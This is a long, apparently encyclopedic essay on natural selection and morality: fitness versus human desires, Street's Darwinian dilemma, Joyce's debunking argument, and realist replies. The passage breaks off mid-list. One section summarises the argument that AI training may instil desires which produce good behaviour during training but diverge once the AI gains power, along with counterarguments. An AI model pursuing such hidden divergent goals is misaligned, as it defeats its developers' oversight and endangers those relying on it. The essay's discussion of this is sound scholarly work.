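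Their argument is mainly about the ability to have children. Genes can also affect how many children people want, and this should matter more when people can choose how many to have. They do not measure heritability among people who use modern contraception, so the estimates Collins and Page used seem a better guide.

There is good evidence that some selection on reproduction continues. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that selection favoured women who had their first child earlier, and that selection on reproductive timing was generally strongest among the least educated. Selection for early births is not the same as selection for wanting children, since a woman may also start early because she left school young or did not plan the pregnancy.

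People who use contraception can still want children. In the survey reported in *Fears and desires*, women who used contraception expressed a stronger desire for children than women who did not, perhaps because they were planning when to have them. Selection plausibly now favours wanting children, but no one seems to have measured this directly.

### The dispute between Soares and Grace

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (So8res, 2022), Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, argues that people are not trying to maximise their fitness. He imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a reasoning module that does the same job better, such as leading you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. If losing your taste for art would put off potential partners, the person making the offer would make you more attractive to compensate. A fitness maximiser would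 accept, but Soares would refuse and expects that you would too.

He then makes a more extreme offer, in which you die now and something else uses your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. For a fitness maximiser, this would be close to the best offer imaginable, but most people would find it horrifying.

Soares accepts that people care a great deal about their children, but he doubts that they care whether their children have genomes. If your children could move from their bodies into computers and live happily there, you would probably still love them, even though they no longer carried your DNA.

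One objection, which Soares considers reasonable, is that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase fitness, because selection would already have made it. The AI researcher Alex Turner, commenting on the post as TurnTrout, doubts this because selection acts on genes and may be unable to adjust something as specific as a person's willingness to cheat when they know what they could gain. The Swedish data also suggest that the objection fails under modern conditions, since wanting three children instead of two looks like a small change that would noticeably raise fitness.

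In 2023 Katja Grace, another AI researcher, argued that humans are doing remarkably well by the standards of natural selection. She thinks that natural selection, in the broadest sense, favours whatever continues to exist, of which genes are only one example, and that humanity might last a very long time and even spread to other galaxies. She acknowledged the usual complaint that people who cared about spreading their genes would use modern wealth to raise families of fifty. She also thinks humanity might destroy itself, and does not claim that people are trying as hard as they can to survive.

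Others who share her conclusion can point out that most people still want families and that there are more than eight billion humans, so it would be strange to call the species an evolutionary failure.

Critics replied that natural selection does not favour the survival of a species as such. In the helping model described earlier, selection favoured non-helpers even when they were driving the population towards extinction. Grace could answer that she means something broader than selection on genes, but then she would no longer be disagreeing with Soares about genetic fitness. Another critic noted that surviving and spreading through space would be useful for almost any goal. A species that wanted only to make music might do both, so if humans did them, that would not show that they share a goal with natural selection.

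It is also unclear what should count as success. Throughout the history of life on Earth, selection has favoured genes made of DNA or RNA. If people's descendants replaced their DNA with some other material, we could say either that they had failed to copy their genes or that they had passed on the same information in a new form. Turner points out that the past is consistent with both descriptions. Soares agrees that evolution did not "want" either one, but he doesn't find this reassuring, because people would not care even if evolution had clearly "wanted" them to keep their DNA.

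### Goals, results and power

Separating what people want from what their behaviour achieves can resolve much of this dispute. Soares seems clearly right that fitness is not what people want. People's love for their children does not count against him, because parents also love children they adopt.

Whether people's behaviour still leads to high fitness depends on the comparison. Humans have been far more successful than their closest relatives, the chimpanzees, which number only a few hundred thousand. But the people in the Swedish study could have left many more descendants than they did. The human population grew enormously when fewer children died, even though most parents did not use their growing wealth to have as many children as they could raise. Farming and medicine greatly increased the number of humans, but people valued them mainly because they did not want to go hungry or lose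 their children.

Predicting what people would do with far greater power is much harder. Soares expects their behaviour to move further from what selection favoured, because two goals that usually go together can diverge when someone pursues one of them to an extreme. Contraception is a modest example. If parents could give their children bodies that never fell ill but contained no DNA, many might do so, and the children would flourish without carrying their parents' genes.

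Turner thinks this argument proves too much. He imagines a copy of himself that also values coffee enough to spend $40 a month on it. It seems implausible that this small difference would put the two seriously at odds if both became very powerful. Whether greater power turns a difference in goals into a conflict depends partly on whether the goals compete for the same resources. Someone with enormous wealth could buy all the coffee he wanted and have plenty left, but someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would always have a use for more wealth.

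Selection might also narrow the gap. If some people had a heritable desire for very large families and the means to raise them, their descendants would make up a growing share of the population. But this would take many generations, and people with enough control over their own biology could change their desires or their genes much sooner. We cannot predict from current birth rates which would happen.

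### What the gap implies about AI

Soares and Grace disagree about human evolution partly because they see it as evidence about AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to behave well may not make it want what its developers want. They compare this with the human taste for sweetness, which people now satisfy with sucralose. An AI might likewise acquire desires that lead to good behaviour during training but to very different behaviour once it has more power. Sotala denies that selection has a target but accepts a weaker version of this argument.

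Quintin Pope, also an AI researcher, replied in 2023 that selection and AI training work too differently for the comparison to tell us much. Selection changes genomes, which set up the brain and its basic rewards. Each person then learns most of what they value during their own life, and selection cannot correct this learning as it happens. AI training repeatedly and directly adjusts the network that produces the behaviour. Pope thinks a better comparison is how a person's experiences and rewards shape their values. In a 2025 review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill added that developers can test an AI in many deliberately varied situations and change its training if they dislike what they see.

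These differences make human evolution a poor guide to how likely AI training is to go wrong. They do not rule out failure, because a network could still learn to behave well for reasons its developers did not intend. Human evolution shows that a process can reliably produce useful behaviour without producing a desire for the result that made the behaviour useful. Researchers will have to study AI systems directly to find out how often this happens in them.

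## The claim that rightness plays no role in selection

The indifference claim is that a moral judgement's correctness plays no role in whether selection favours it. Whether the claim is true depends partly on what makes a moral judgement correct.

### Moral realism

Moral realists believe that some moral truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) gives the example that Hitler was morally depraved. This depends on Hitler's own values, because he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. But given the values he had, realists think he was depraved whatever he or anyone else thinks about it, or would think after any amount of reflection.

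On a realist view, a man's values could be fully consistent and still be wrong. Antirealist views can also allow that people are sometimes wrong about morality. Suppose that what a man ought to do is whatever he would judge he ought to do once he had made all his values consistent. He might then owe his brother an apology without realising it, but only because of other values he holds. Street counts this view as antirealist.

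Realists disagree about what moral facts are. Naturalists think moral facts are natural facts, perhaps about welfare or cooperation, much as water is H2O. Such facts can affect people's lives. Non-naturalists think moral facts cannot be reduced to natural ones, and as Street describes their view, moral facts do not cause anything.

### Three readings of the claim

The indifference claim can mean at least three things:

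- Selection has no moral standard: nothing in the process represents right and wrong, or checks people's judgements against them.
- Rightness explains nothing about selection: biologists can explain why some moral judgements spread and others did not without mentioning which of them are correct.
- Selection is unrelated to rightness: if the judgements it favoured are correct, this is only by luck.

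Rightness could help to explain what selection favoured even though, as hardly anyone disputes, selection has no moral standard. Selection is not a mind and has no standards of any kind, including one for accurate eyesight. Accuracy still explains why good eyesight spread, because animals that misjudged where a cliff ended were more likely to fall off it.

Even if rightness explains nothing about selection, the two could still be related. Biologists can explain why haemoglobin spread without mentioning its colour, but it is no accident that human blood is always red. Similarly, the judgement that parents should feed their babies may have spread only because fed babies survived. Suppose it is also true, as many realists think, that suffering is bad. Hungry babies suffer, so feeding them is right as well as good for fitness. Selection would then have led parents to a correct judgement, and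 not by luck, even though its correctness did not help it to spread. (A sceptic may ask how anyone knows that suffering is bad if that belief evolved too, but this is a question about knowledge rather than about selection.)

Street compares the idea that selection is unrelated to moral truth with setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by a fluke. She does not think human values are mostly mistaken. She uses the comparison in a dilemma for realists, who she says must either accept that selection is unrelated to moral truth or claim that it led people to moral truths because grasping them was useful. Most of the debate about the first option concerns her reasons for rejecting the second.

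### Darwin's bees

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin proposed that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once it became about as intelligent as a human, but he did not expect every such animal to develop the same one. If people grew up in exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees do, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

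Darwin thought bees had acquired these instincts because the instincts served the community. A creature with a bee's instincts and a human's intelligence would sometimes feel torn between a lasting instinct and a passing one. If it spared its brother on a passing impulse, it would later feel dissatisfied and think it ought to have killed him.

Darwin could work out what these people would see as their duty from how a hive works, without knowing whether it would be right for them to kill their brothers. The example therefore supports the view that rightness explains nothing about selection.

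A realist can answer that duties depend on circumstances, so people who lived like bees might really have different ones. This is harder to believe in Street's example. If humans had evolved more like lions, men would often have felt that the situation called for killing another man's children. The mothers would not have held it against them, and would soon have accepted them as mates. Most realists would presumably say such people were making a terrible mistake. They can say this consistently, but would still have to explain the mistake by its effect on reproduction.

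The philosopher Henry Sidgwick remarked that a superior bee would want a milder way of limiting the population. Darwin was doubtful, since many human societies had used infanticide for this purpose. But Darwin's answer leaves open the possibility, raised by Sidgwick's remark, that bees capable of reasoning might come to criticise their own instincts. The indifference claim is only about what selection favours, so people could have reached some moral truths by reasoning even if selection never favoured anyone for grasping them.

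### Two explanations of the same judgements

Street begins with judgements common in many cultures, such as that people owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that people who treat you well deserve good treatment in return. She doubts that explicit judgements like these are heritable. She thinks selection acted on older, simpler tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its young, and that these tendencies later influenced what people judged to be right. She then compares two explanations of why selection favoured them.

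On the "tracking account", the moral judgements that selection favoured are true, and ancestors who could grasp such truths left more descendants. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that selection might have favoured the human ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured the giraffe's long neck.

According to the "adaptive link account", the judgements spread because they linked circumstances to useful responses. The judgement that one ought to return favours links receiving help to giving it. Similarly, a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface, and a Venus flytrap snaps shut when an insect lands on it. People can reflect on a judgement and revise it, unlike a reflex, but both could have spread for the same kind of reason.

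Street prefers the adaptive link account partly because it assumes less. Both accounts refer to our ancestors, their circumstances and their behaviour, but only the tracking account also needs moral truths. Parents who thought they should care for their children tended to care for them, and so had more children who survived. Adding that these parents were right does not seem to explain anything further.

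She also finds the tracking account unclear. An animal obviously benefits from knowing about a fire that could burn it or a predator that could eat it. But some truths are not worth detecting. Most organisms would gain nothing from sensing electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and would waste energy on the organ required. Moral truths, as non-naturalists understand them, cannot harm anyone in the way a fire or predator can, so it is hard to see how grasping them would have helped our ancestors to reproduce.

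The tracking account works well for eyesight. Suppose two people each see what looks like solid ground and step forward, but only one is right, and the other falls. They had the same belief and took the same step, so their different outcomes depend on whether the belief was true. Now suppose two parents each believe that they ought to feed their babies, and do so. Both babies live. If we try to imagine that only one parent was right, this seems to make no difference to how many children either raises.

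Finally, Street thinks that the adaptive link account explains more than the tracking account. It explains why so many common moral judgements concern survival, family and returning favours. On the tracking account, it is a remarkable coincidence that the true moral judgements are the ones that would have spread anyway. The adaptive link account can also explain why people tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, although many now believe that this is wrong. And it explains why hardly anyone thinks that plants are more valuable than people, or that the colour purple is a reason to scream. Such judgements would have been useless or harmful to our ancestors, and the tracking account adds only that they are false.

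Defenders of tracking could reply that accurate mechanisms also make mistakes. Eyesight is generally reliable but subject to illusions, and hostility to outsiders might be a kind of moral illusion. This is a fair answer to one of Street's examples, but it does not explain how truth helped where people's judgements are correct.

### When rightness is a natural fact

The example of the two parents assumes that one could be right and the other wrong even if they were otherwise the same, which naturalists deny. If feeding a baby is right because it benefits the baby, it cannot be right for only one parent when both babies benefit equally. And if that benefit helped the judgement to spread, then the judgement spread partly because of what made it correct.

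Sterelny and Fraser (2017) argue in *Evolution and Moral Realism* that moral facts are facts about cooperation and the practices that support or undermine it. On their view, a true moral rule belongs to a set of rules that would, if adopted, come close to maximising stable cooperation, with the benefits suitably shared. Whether a rule meets this standard does not depend on anyone's opinion, so a society convinced that blood feuds are honourable could be mistaken.

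They describe several ways people could come to accept true rules. People notice how others react to kindness or cruelty, and those reactions move them. They can see whether neighbours with different rules help one another or feud. Communities with rules that support cooperation tend to do better than communities without them. Individuals also benefit from recognising who is really fair and trustworthy, because they can choose better partners.

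Their main example is the rule against cruelty, which they think spread partly because it is true. If human psychology had made stable cooperation depend on cruel punishments with wide public support, people would probably have come to accept a different rule. On this view, moral beliefs respond to moral facts somewhat as beliefs about a cliff's edge respond to where the edge is.

Sterelny and Fraser do not claim that all moral beliefs have this kind of history. They compare morality with ancient astronomy. Ancient people were wrong about almost everything about the structure of the heavens, but they could find their way and tell the seasons by the stars. Moral beliefs are often less accurate than ancient astronomy because people have reasons to conform to their neighbours' mistakes. Where custom forbids men to talk to women, a man who ignores the custom seems strange and unreliable, even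 if everyone would be better off without it. Powerful people can also influence moral opinion for their own benefit.

The main difficulty is showing that facts about cooperation are moral facts. Evolving Thoughts' *Morality and evolution 2 moral facts* agrees that cooperation benefits social creatures but asks what makes this a moral point, since people treat a rule such as "murder is wrong" as an end in itself. Darwin's bees raise the same difficulty. If a human hive cooperated best by killing brothers, Sterelny and Fraser would apparently have to say that killing them was right. They do accept a similar but milder conclusion, that in some possible societies the best rules might allow people to enjoy the suffering of those who deserve it. Millum (2008), in *A Biological Alternative to Moral Explanations*, uses an account of morality's biological function to identify a natural kind that could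 play the explanatory role naturalists give to moral facts.

Street replies to naturalists by asking how they decide which natural facts are the moral ones. One person may identify rightness with cooperation and another with total welfare. To settle the matter, philosophers rely on moral judgements they already have, which selection has influenced. Knowing the answer would not have helped our ancestors either, because someone who understood how to cooperate would have gained from it whether or not morality is about cooperation.

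The claim that rightness plays no role in selection seems to depend on whether facts about cooperation are moral facts. Biology can show that these facts influenced which judgements spread. If they are moral facts, the claim is false, at least as a claim about explanation. But biology alone cannot show that they are moral facts.

### Artiga's replies to Street

Artiga, in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account without relying on any particular view of what moral facts are. He points out that Street's argument begins by supposing that realism is true. If so, both accounts include moral facts, and the adaptive link account is no more economical. If she does not suppose this, she is only repeating the old complaint that realists believe in more things than antirealists do. The reply has some force against an argument that realism is false, but less against the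 indifference claim, because believing that moral facts exist is not a reason to include them in an explanation of selection.

Artiga argues that Street's complaint that the tracking account is unclear is also old, because philosophers had long asked how moral facts could have effects. Naturalists can answer that moral facts are natural facts, and natural facts have effects. Some non-naturalists have an answer too. Russ Shafer-Landau, for example, thinks that moral facts inherit their effects from the natural facts that constitute them. According to Artiga, Street would have to refute all such answers before she could rule out the tracking account.

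Artiga's most original reply is that the two accounts need not compete. Cockroaches have tiny hairs at the rear that detect moving air. When a predator disturbs the air, a neuron fires and the cockroach runs the other way. To explain why this mechanism evolved, we have to mention both that the neuron's firing made cockroaches run and that it often happened when a predator was near. Moral judgements might likewise have spread both because they led to useful behaviour and because they were often true.

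The two explanations are compatible in the case of the cockroach, but only because running was useful when a predator was present. To complete the comparison, a realist has to identify a moral fact that made the behaviour useful. Naturalists can suggest facts about cooperation or welfare, but non-naturalists have a harder task. Artiga claims to show only that the usual objections fail to refute the tracking account, not that the account is true.

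He also discusses a model by the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a brain state comes to represent something only after selection has favoured its effects. The state cannot have spread by being true, because at first it represented nothing, but it ends up tracking what it represents. Moral judgements could therefore track moral facts even if their truth played no part in their spread. But the model works only if some fact made the state's effects useful, so it does not remove the realist's difficulty.

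David Copp, another naturalist, thinks morality is roughly about meeting the needs of a society. As Artiga explains, Copp argues that meeting those needs is also roughly what raised fitness, so evolved judgements would tend to come close to the truth. Artiga doubts this is enough. Street accepts that widespread moral judgements overlap with what raised fitness, and she challenges realists to explain why the moral truths should overlap with it too.

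### Rules that people enforce

Moral truth might also have influenced human evolution through the rules that people enforced. *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (Cofnas, 2020) argues that natural selection by itself explains moral rules less well than Street supposes. An inherited wish to look after one's own children, for example, is different from a rule that everyone should look after theirs. Cofnas draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that majorities in early human groups united to impose rules, and that this favoured the evolution of a conscience.

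People who make rules have aims, unlike natural selection. If some rule-makers had discovered moral truths by reasoning and had enforced rules based on those truths, the gene-culture coevolution described earlier could have given later generations intuitions that matched them. Cofnas calls this process "realist social selection".

Cofnas thinks this could have happened but probably did not. Anthropological evidence suggests that early humans deliberately made rules to protect their independence and advance their common interests. But people can want these things without knowing any moral truths. Suppose a group stops its strongest hunter from taking all the meat. The others may have seen that he was being unjust, or they may just have been hungry. The same rule, enforced for either reason, would have had the same effect on later generations. Cofnas concludes that moral facts are not needed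 to explain people's moral beliefs. A naturalist could reply that protecting everyone's interests is what makes the rule right, which leads back to the question of which natural facts are moral ones.

### Fitness is not a moral standard

Other writers have reasoned in the opposite direction, from what selection favours to what is right. The biologist T. H. Huxley argued against this in his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He held that societies make moral progress by combating the process that produced them, not by imitating it. He thought they should aim at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive" rather than the survival of the fittest.

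George Williams (1988), in *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, defended Huxley but thought he had been too mild in calling nature morally indifferent. Williams thought this described lightning well, but not a rattlesnake, whose weapons evolved for use on victims. He called natural selection grossly immoral, meaning that its results are morally repugnant, as pacifists think the results of war are. He did not mean that anyone intended them.

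Williams was attacking what the psychologist Donald Campbell called "normative biologism", the habit of looking to nature for moral guidance. Naturalists had found moral lessons in monkeys that groom one another and in worker bees that die for the hive. He replied that biologists could explain most apparent generosity by kinship, reciprocity or manipulation, and that animals also do much that nobody would want to imitate. When a male langur monkey takes over a group of females, he may try to kill their unweaned infants. A mother often fights him, but if he succeeds, she soon becomes fertile again and mates with him. In one ground squirrel colony, other ground squirrels killed about 8% of the young.

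Williams also thought that selection between groups would be no better morally than selection between individuals, because a group succeeds in it by driving others to extinction. He wrote that preferring it would be like thinking systematic genocide morally better than random murder.

Infanticide by male langurs shows that selection can favour a behaviour without making it right. People who object to killing infants do not change their minds when they learn that the killer will leave more offspring. But being favoured by selection does not make a behaviour wrong either, since selection also favoured the mother's efforts to protect her infant. Williams's further claim, that what is normal in the living world is normally wrong, therefore does not follow.

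Huxley found it paradoxical that a process he regarded as an enemy of morality had produced moral beings. Williams answered that selection is "abysmally stupid", since it favours whatever spreads genes now, regardless of later effects. Selection for swinging through trees helped produce a hand that can turn a doorknob. Similarly, capacities that evolved for favouring relatives and making profitable deals can now lead people to help strangers.

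Naturalists about morality can agree with Huxley and Williams that fitness is not the moral standard. When Sterelny and Fraser say that moral knowledge helps people succeed, they mean that it advances people's interests, and they note that what advances people's interests may not increase their fitness. On their view, a rule that made everyone's life go better could be a good rule even if people who followed it had fewer children.

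## Arguments that evolution undermines moral knowledge

If the indifference claim is true, people may still be right about most moral questions. But they have reason to wonder how they could know this, since selection would have favoured the same judgements whether or not they were correct. A debunking argument goes further and concludes that a belief loses its justification once the person who holds it knows where it came from. It does not need to show that the belief is false. Street and the philosopher Richard Joyce each published such an argument in 2006, and most of the later debate is about one or both of these arguments.

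### Street's dilemma

Street's argument covers all evaluative judgements, including judgements about what people have reason to do as well as about what is morally right. In outline:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced which evaluative judgements people make.
2. According to realists, some evaluative truths hold independently of everyone's evaluative attitudes.
3. Realists must therefore either deny or accept that selection's influence is related to these truths.
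4. If they deny it, most evaluative judgements are probably wrong, since only an extraordinary coincidence could have made them right.
5. If they accept it, they have to say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp evaluative truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.
6. Realists therefore have no acceptable account of how evolution relates to evaluative truth.

In support of premise 1, Street lists six common judgements and then reverses each of them.

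| Common judgement | Reversed judgement |
|---|---|
| If something would help you survive, that is a reason to do it | It is a reason not to do it |
| If something would benefit a relative, that is a reason to do it | It is a reason not to do it |
| We owe more to our own children than to strangers | We owe more to strangers than to our own children |
| If someone treats you well, you have a reason to treat them well | You have a reason to harm them |
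| Altruistic people deserve admiration and reward | They deserve dislike and punishment |
| If someone harms you on purpose, you have a reason to shun or punish them | You have a reason to seek them out and reward them |

A creature that made the reversed judgements would walk off cliffs and attack its own young. Street says that widespread judgements of this kind would be powerful evidence that selection had little influence. Instead, people in many cultures make the judgements on the list. She adds that chimpanzees seem to feel drawn to help others that have groomed them or shared food with them. The list shows that human values fit what selection would favour, but it can't show by itself that selection produced them. Parents could have passed these values on by teaching, and few children taught the reversed judgements would have grown up.

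Premise 4 depends on Street's view that so many value systems are logically possible that selection would be very unlikely to hit on the true one by luck. For premise 5, she relies on the comparison in the previous section, in which the useful effects of moral judgements explained them better than their truth did.

Street finds it far-fetched that most of our values are mistaken, and she blames realism for leading to that conclusion.

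### Joyce's pill

In *The Evolution of Morality*, Joyce imagines one pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo and another that makes them believe he lost. You have always believed he lost, and one day you discover that someone once slipped you the second pill. Your belief is true, and the discovery doesn't show otherwise. But the pill would have made you believe it whatever had happened at Waterloo, so you should stop relying on the belief until you have checked a history book.

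Joyce thinks that evolution gave people moral beliefs in a similar way. He hypothesises that selection favoured a moral conscience because the benefits of cooperating are often distant, while the benefits of cheating are immediate. Someone who thinks that cheating is wrong, and not just unwise, finds the temptation easier to resist. That belief would help just as much if nothing were right or wrong. Joyce concludes that people have no grounds for thinking their moral beliefs true or false unless they can find other evidence.

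Joyce's hypothesis is about why humans make moral judgements at all, whereas Street's is about which judgements they make. Street gives up realism to keep moral knowledge, while Joyce gives up the claim that we have moral knowledge. He has also argued that there are no moral facts, and that people should keep talking about morality as a useful fiction. One of his three arguments for this in a later book, *Morality: From Error to Fiction*, is that moral intuitions are too unreliable to justify anything. In *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, Jaquet (2025) replies that Joyce's reasons for distrusting them do not withstand scrutiny.

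A history book can settle the question in the case of the pill, but it is less clear what could do the same in ethics, so *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon 2021) offers a closer comparison. Human explorers meet aliens who refuse to enter certain regions of their planet. When asked why, the aliens say that the regions are forbidden, and seem surprised that anyone needs to ask. Their philosophers argue about whether the point is to minimise the total time that anyone spends in these regions, or whether each of them has a duty to stay out that other duties can outweigh. The explorers find lead underground and work out that the regions once contained radioactive thorium. The radiation never made the aliens or their children ill, but it altered the genes in their eggs and sperm, so selection favoured an aversion to the regions, which the aliens experience as an obligation.

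Koon thinks that once the aliens hear this, they are no longer justified in believing that the regions are forbidden, at least if they take the prohibition to be independent of their attitudes. If human moral beliefs have a similar history, the same conclusion seems to apply to them.

### Did selection shape moral beliefs?

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* (Arnon Levy and Yair Levy, 2020) objects that philosophers have mostly debated what an evolutionary explanation of moral beliefs would imply, without checking whether there is a good one.

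Some critics think Joyce's hypothesis, that moral beliefs evolved because they helped people resist temptation, explains too much. People also need to resist temptation when they store food for the winter or build a shelter, so selection should also have given them strong beliefs about what is prudent, and perhaps about what the evidence supports. If such a history discredits a belief, it would also discredit beliefs about evidence, which Joyce needs for his own argument.

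Joyce also relied on the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who reported that American children of about three already distinguish moral rules from conventions. Later studies found that people in different cultures differ in which rules they treat as moral, and some found that the distinction appears only in the late teens. Brain scans have not revealed a single mechanism for moral judgement either. In one study, participants read about acts that were disgusting, harmful or dishonest, and no brain region was active in all judgements of wrongness and only in those. The brain-scan finding is weak evidence, because selection may have put existing mechanisms to a new use, as Levy and Levy acknowledge.

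They argue, against Street, that culture explains the content of moral beliefs better than biology does. Attitudes to slavery and to the position of women changed within a few centuries, much faster than natural selection works. They also suspect that she chose examples that suit her argument. Many people believe that racism is deplorable and that future generations matter, although it is hard to see how these beliefs would raise fitness. And few people believe that it is permissible to kill one's stepchildren, although acting on this belief might raise fitness.

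Street can answer that selection influenced only simple tendencies, and that culture and reflection have since led people away from some of them. This is reasonable, but she then needs evidence for the tendencies themselves. The best evidence is for the aversion to sex with childhood companions and the tendency to help them. It suggests that evolution has some influence on what people judge to be right, but it falls well short of supporting her claim that selection has "thoroughly saturated" human values.

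Koon argues that it would be enough for debunkers if selection had disposed people to accept two very general ideas: that other people's lives have value, and that people sometimes ought to do things that they don't want to do and won't benefit from. Nearly every ethical theory assumes both, so those theories would be undermined if these ideas lost their justification.

McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, argues that it does not matter much for moral knowledge whether genes or culture shaped our moral beliefs. Beliefs that spread through culture also compete, and they can spread without being true. The belief that contraception is wrong may spread because people who hold it have more children. The belief that one's group should impose its way of life on others may spread because its believers conquer their neighbours. Even belief in equal access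 to education may have spread partly because it brings wealth.

McKay's reply makes the premise easier to defend but the argument less scientific. Biologists have well-tested models of how selection acts on genes. Nobody has comparable evidence about why most moral beliefs spread through most cultures, and some of the people who spread them did so by giving reasons. If those reasons were good, the beliefs did not spread only because of their economic or military effects.

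Hanson makes a different objection to the same premise in *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, arguing that debunkers conflate two claims. The first, that selection explains why the population consists of people with certain moral beliefs, is plausibly true but has no bearing on whether those beliefs are justified. The second, that selection explains why a given person holds them, would bear on justification but is, she thinks, false.

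If a choir admits only people who can sing in tune, the auditions explain why all its members can, but not why Maria, who is one of them, can. She can because of her ear and her lessons, and she could have sung in tune without ever auditioning. Selection likewise helps to explain why the world is full of people who think they should feed their babies, but why one particular mother thinks so depends on her genes, her upbringing and her reasons.

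The distinction is real, but it may not help the realist much. Suppose a factory throws away every thermometer that ever shows anything other than 20 degrees. Each remaining thermometer sticks at 20 because of some fault of its own, not because of the factory's selection. But someone who buys one and learns how the factory chose it has good reason to doubt what it shows. Facts about who or what survived can be evidence of unreliability even if they do not explain any individual case. Whether moral beliefs are like these thermometers depends on the later premises.

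### Is the match a coincidence?

Several realists accept that selection influenced moral beliefs and did not favour them for being true, but deny that the beliefs' truth would then be a coincidence. They offer "third-factor" explanations, which use a further fact to connect what selection favoured with what is good.

David Enoch assumes that survival, or whatever else selection tends to promote, is at least somewhat good. Selection would have led people to value things that help them survive, and if survival is good, these things usually are worth valuing. Erik Wielenberg assumes that people have rights. He thinks that a creature has rights because of certain mental capacities, and that it needs those capacities to believe it has rights. Any creature that believes it has rights would then be correct, however it came to believe this.

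In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune develops a version based on pleasure and pain, and considers two possibilities rather than simply assuming that pleasure is good.

Suppose that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain is usually bad. Selection made people enjoy things that raised fitness, such as nourishing food, sex and their children's welfare. People tend to judge that what they enjoy is good and, if the supposition is right, these judgements will usually be true. By making food pleasant, selection made eating it good and also led people to believe that it was good, so our ancestors did not have to detect some goodness that food already had.

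If pleasure is not usually good or pain is not usually bad, then most of our evaluative beliefs are probably false. Skarsaune thinks that this conditional is true and that realists were already committed to it, so it does not count against them.

He admits that selection may also have influenced people's values in ways unrelated to pleasure, for example by making them return favours, admire altruists or favour their own group. But he thinks these influences are weaker, because people manage to reject them. Christians are taught to love their enemies, Nietzsche did not admire altruism, and many people now reject favouritism towards their own group.

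However, Skarsaune's assumption is only about what is good for the person who feels the pleasure, which leaves out most of morality. If the men among Street's lion-like people enjoyed killing other men's children, then on Skarsaune's account their belief that doing so is good for them would tend to be true. The account does not settle whether they would also be right to believe that they may do it, and a moral realist most wants to defend judgements of this second kind.

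The main objection to all third-factor explanations is that they assume what is in doubt. People believe that survival and pleasure are good, but selection would have given them these beliefs anyway. Koon illustrates the problem with a man named Alex, whose colleague tells him she has put a drug in his coffee. Half the people who take it have vivid hallucinations of geese. On the way home, Alex sees three geese in a field. He reasons that he can't be hallucinating, because there are three geese there and he can see them. Even if the geese are real, this is a bad argument, because he relies on the experiences he has reason to doubt. Koon thinks realists do the same when they use the goodness of survival to show that their moral beliefs are reliable. Without moral intuitions, he says, we would have no more reason to connect goodness with survival than with death and misery.

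Realists can reply that any account of why a faculty is reliable has to use that faculty's results at some point. Biologists explain why eyesight is accurate by describing cliffs and predators, which people know about through their senses. Sinclair (2018), in *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology*, argues that it is reasonable to make some assumptions about moral truth when explaining how people could know it. Anyone who objects must show that these assumptions are unreasonable without making the debunking argument unnecessary.

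Koon's aliens could give an explanation of the same form as Enoch's. They could say that staying out of the forbidden regions is right, that selection led them to stay out, and that it is therefore no coincidence that their beliefs are true. This would not reassure anyone who doubted whether the regions were forbidden. A realist might answer that the aliens' taboo never protected anyone, whereas feeding a baby benefits the baby. This difference is important if benefits matter morally, but that is part of what the debunker questions.

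Third-factor explanations therefore achieve less than their defenders hope. They show that if survival or pleasure is good, evolved beliefs could match independent moral truths without an unlikely coincidence. But they do not give someone who has come to doubt her moral beliefs a reason to trust them again. She needs such a reason only if she had good grounds for doubt to begin with.

### What counts as a reason for doubt

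Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, agrees that realists may not defend their moral beliefs by relying on them. She argues that the same restriction prevents debunkers from making their case. A debunker could rely on either of two principles:

- the no-support principle: if you have no good reason to think that your belief is true, you cannot rationally keep it;
- the error principle: if you have good reason to think that your belief is mistaken, you cannot rationally keep it.

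Under the no-support principle, we may rely on a belief only if we have good reason to trust it, while under the error principle we may rely on it unless we have good reason to think it is mistaken. Both principles require that reason to be independent of the beliefs in question.

The no-support principle rules out too much. We can check our eyes against our ears, but we cannot check all our senses together without using them. The principle would therefore require us to give up everything we have learned through the senses, including the theory of evolution. The argument would then be a familiar kind of general scepticism that does not depend on evolution.

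The error principle avoids this, but it requires the debunker to show that our moral beliefs are probably mistaken. She therefore has to show that the beliefs that raised fitness differ from the true ones. We can easily find examples if we may use our moral views. Suspicion of people who look different may once have raised fitness, and we think racial discrimination is wrong. But the debunker has asked us to set all our moral beliefs aside. If we do, Vavova argues, morality could be about anything, so we can't say how likely we are to be wrong about it. If the debunker lets us keep some moral beliefs, such as that pain is bad, realists can use them to explain why selection led us roughly in the right direction.

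The problem is worse for an argument against realism about all reasons, including reasons to believe things, and Street has extended her argument this far. Suppose every tiger anyone has met was a carnivore. Most people take this as a reason to believe the next one will be too, and selection presumably favoured people who did. A debunker who rejects such judgements offers us a reason to believe that we cannot trust our judgements about reasons to believe.

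Vavova compares debunking with disagreement. If a friend who shares most of your moral views disagrees with you about abortion, you may have reason to reconsider. If a psychopath disagrees with you about abortion and every other moral question, you have much less reason, because you share no ground from which to judge who is mistaken. In general, the more beliefs an argument challenges, the fewer we can use to judge it.

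Koon's reconstruction is partly a response to this objection. By "the moral sense" he means whatever produces people's moral intuitions:

1. We have good reason to think that selection favoured the moral sense mainly for something other than producing true moral beliefs.
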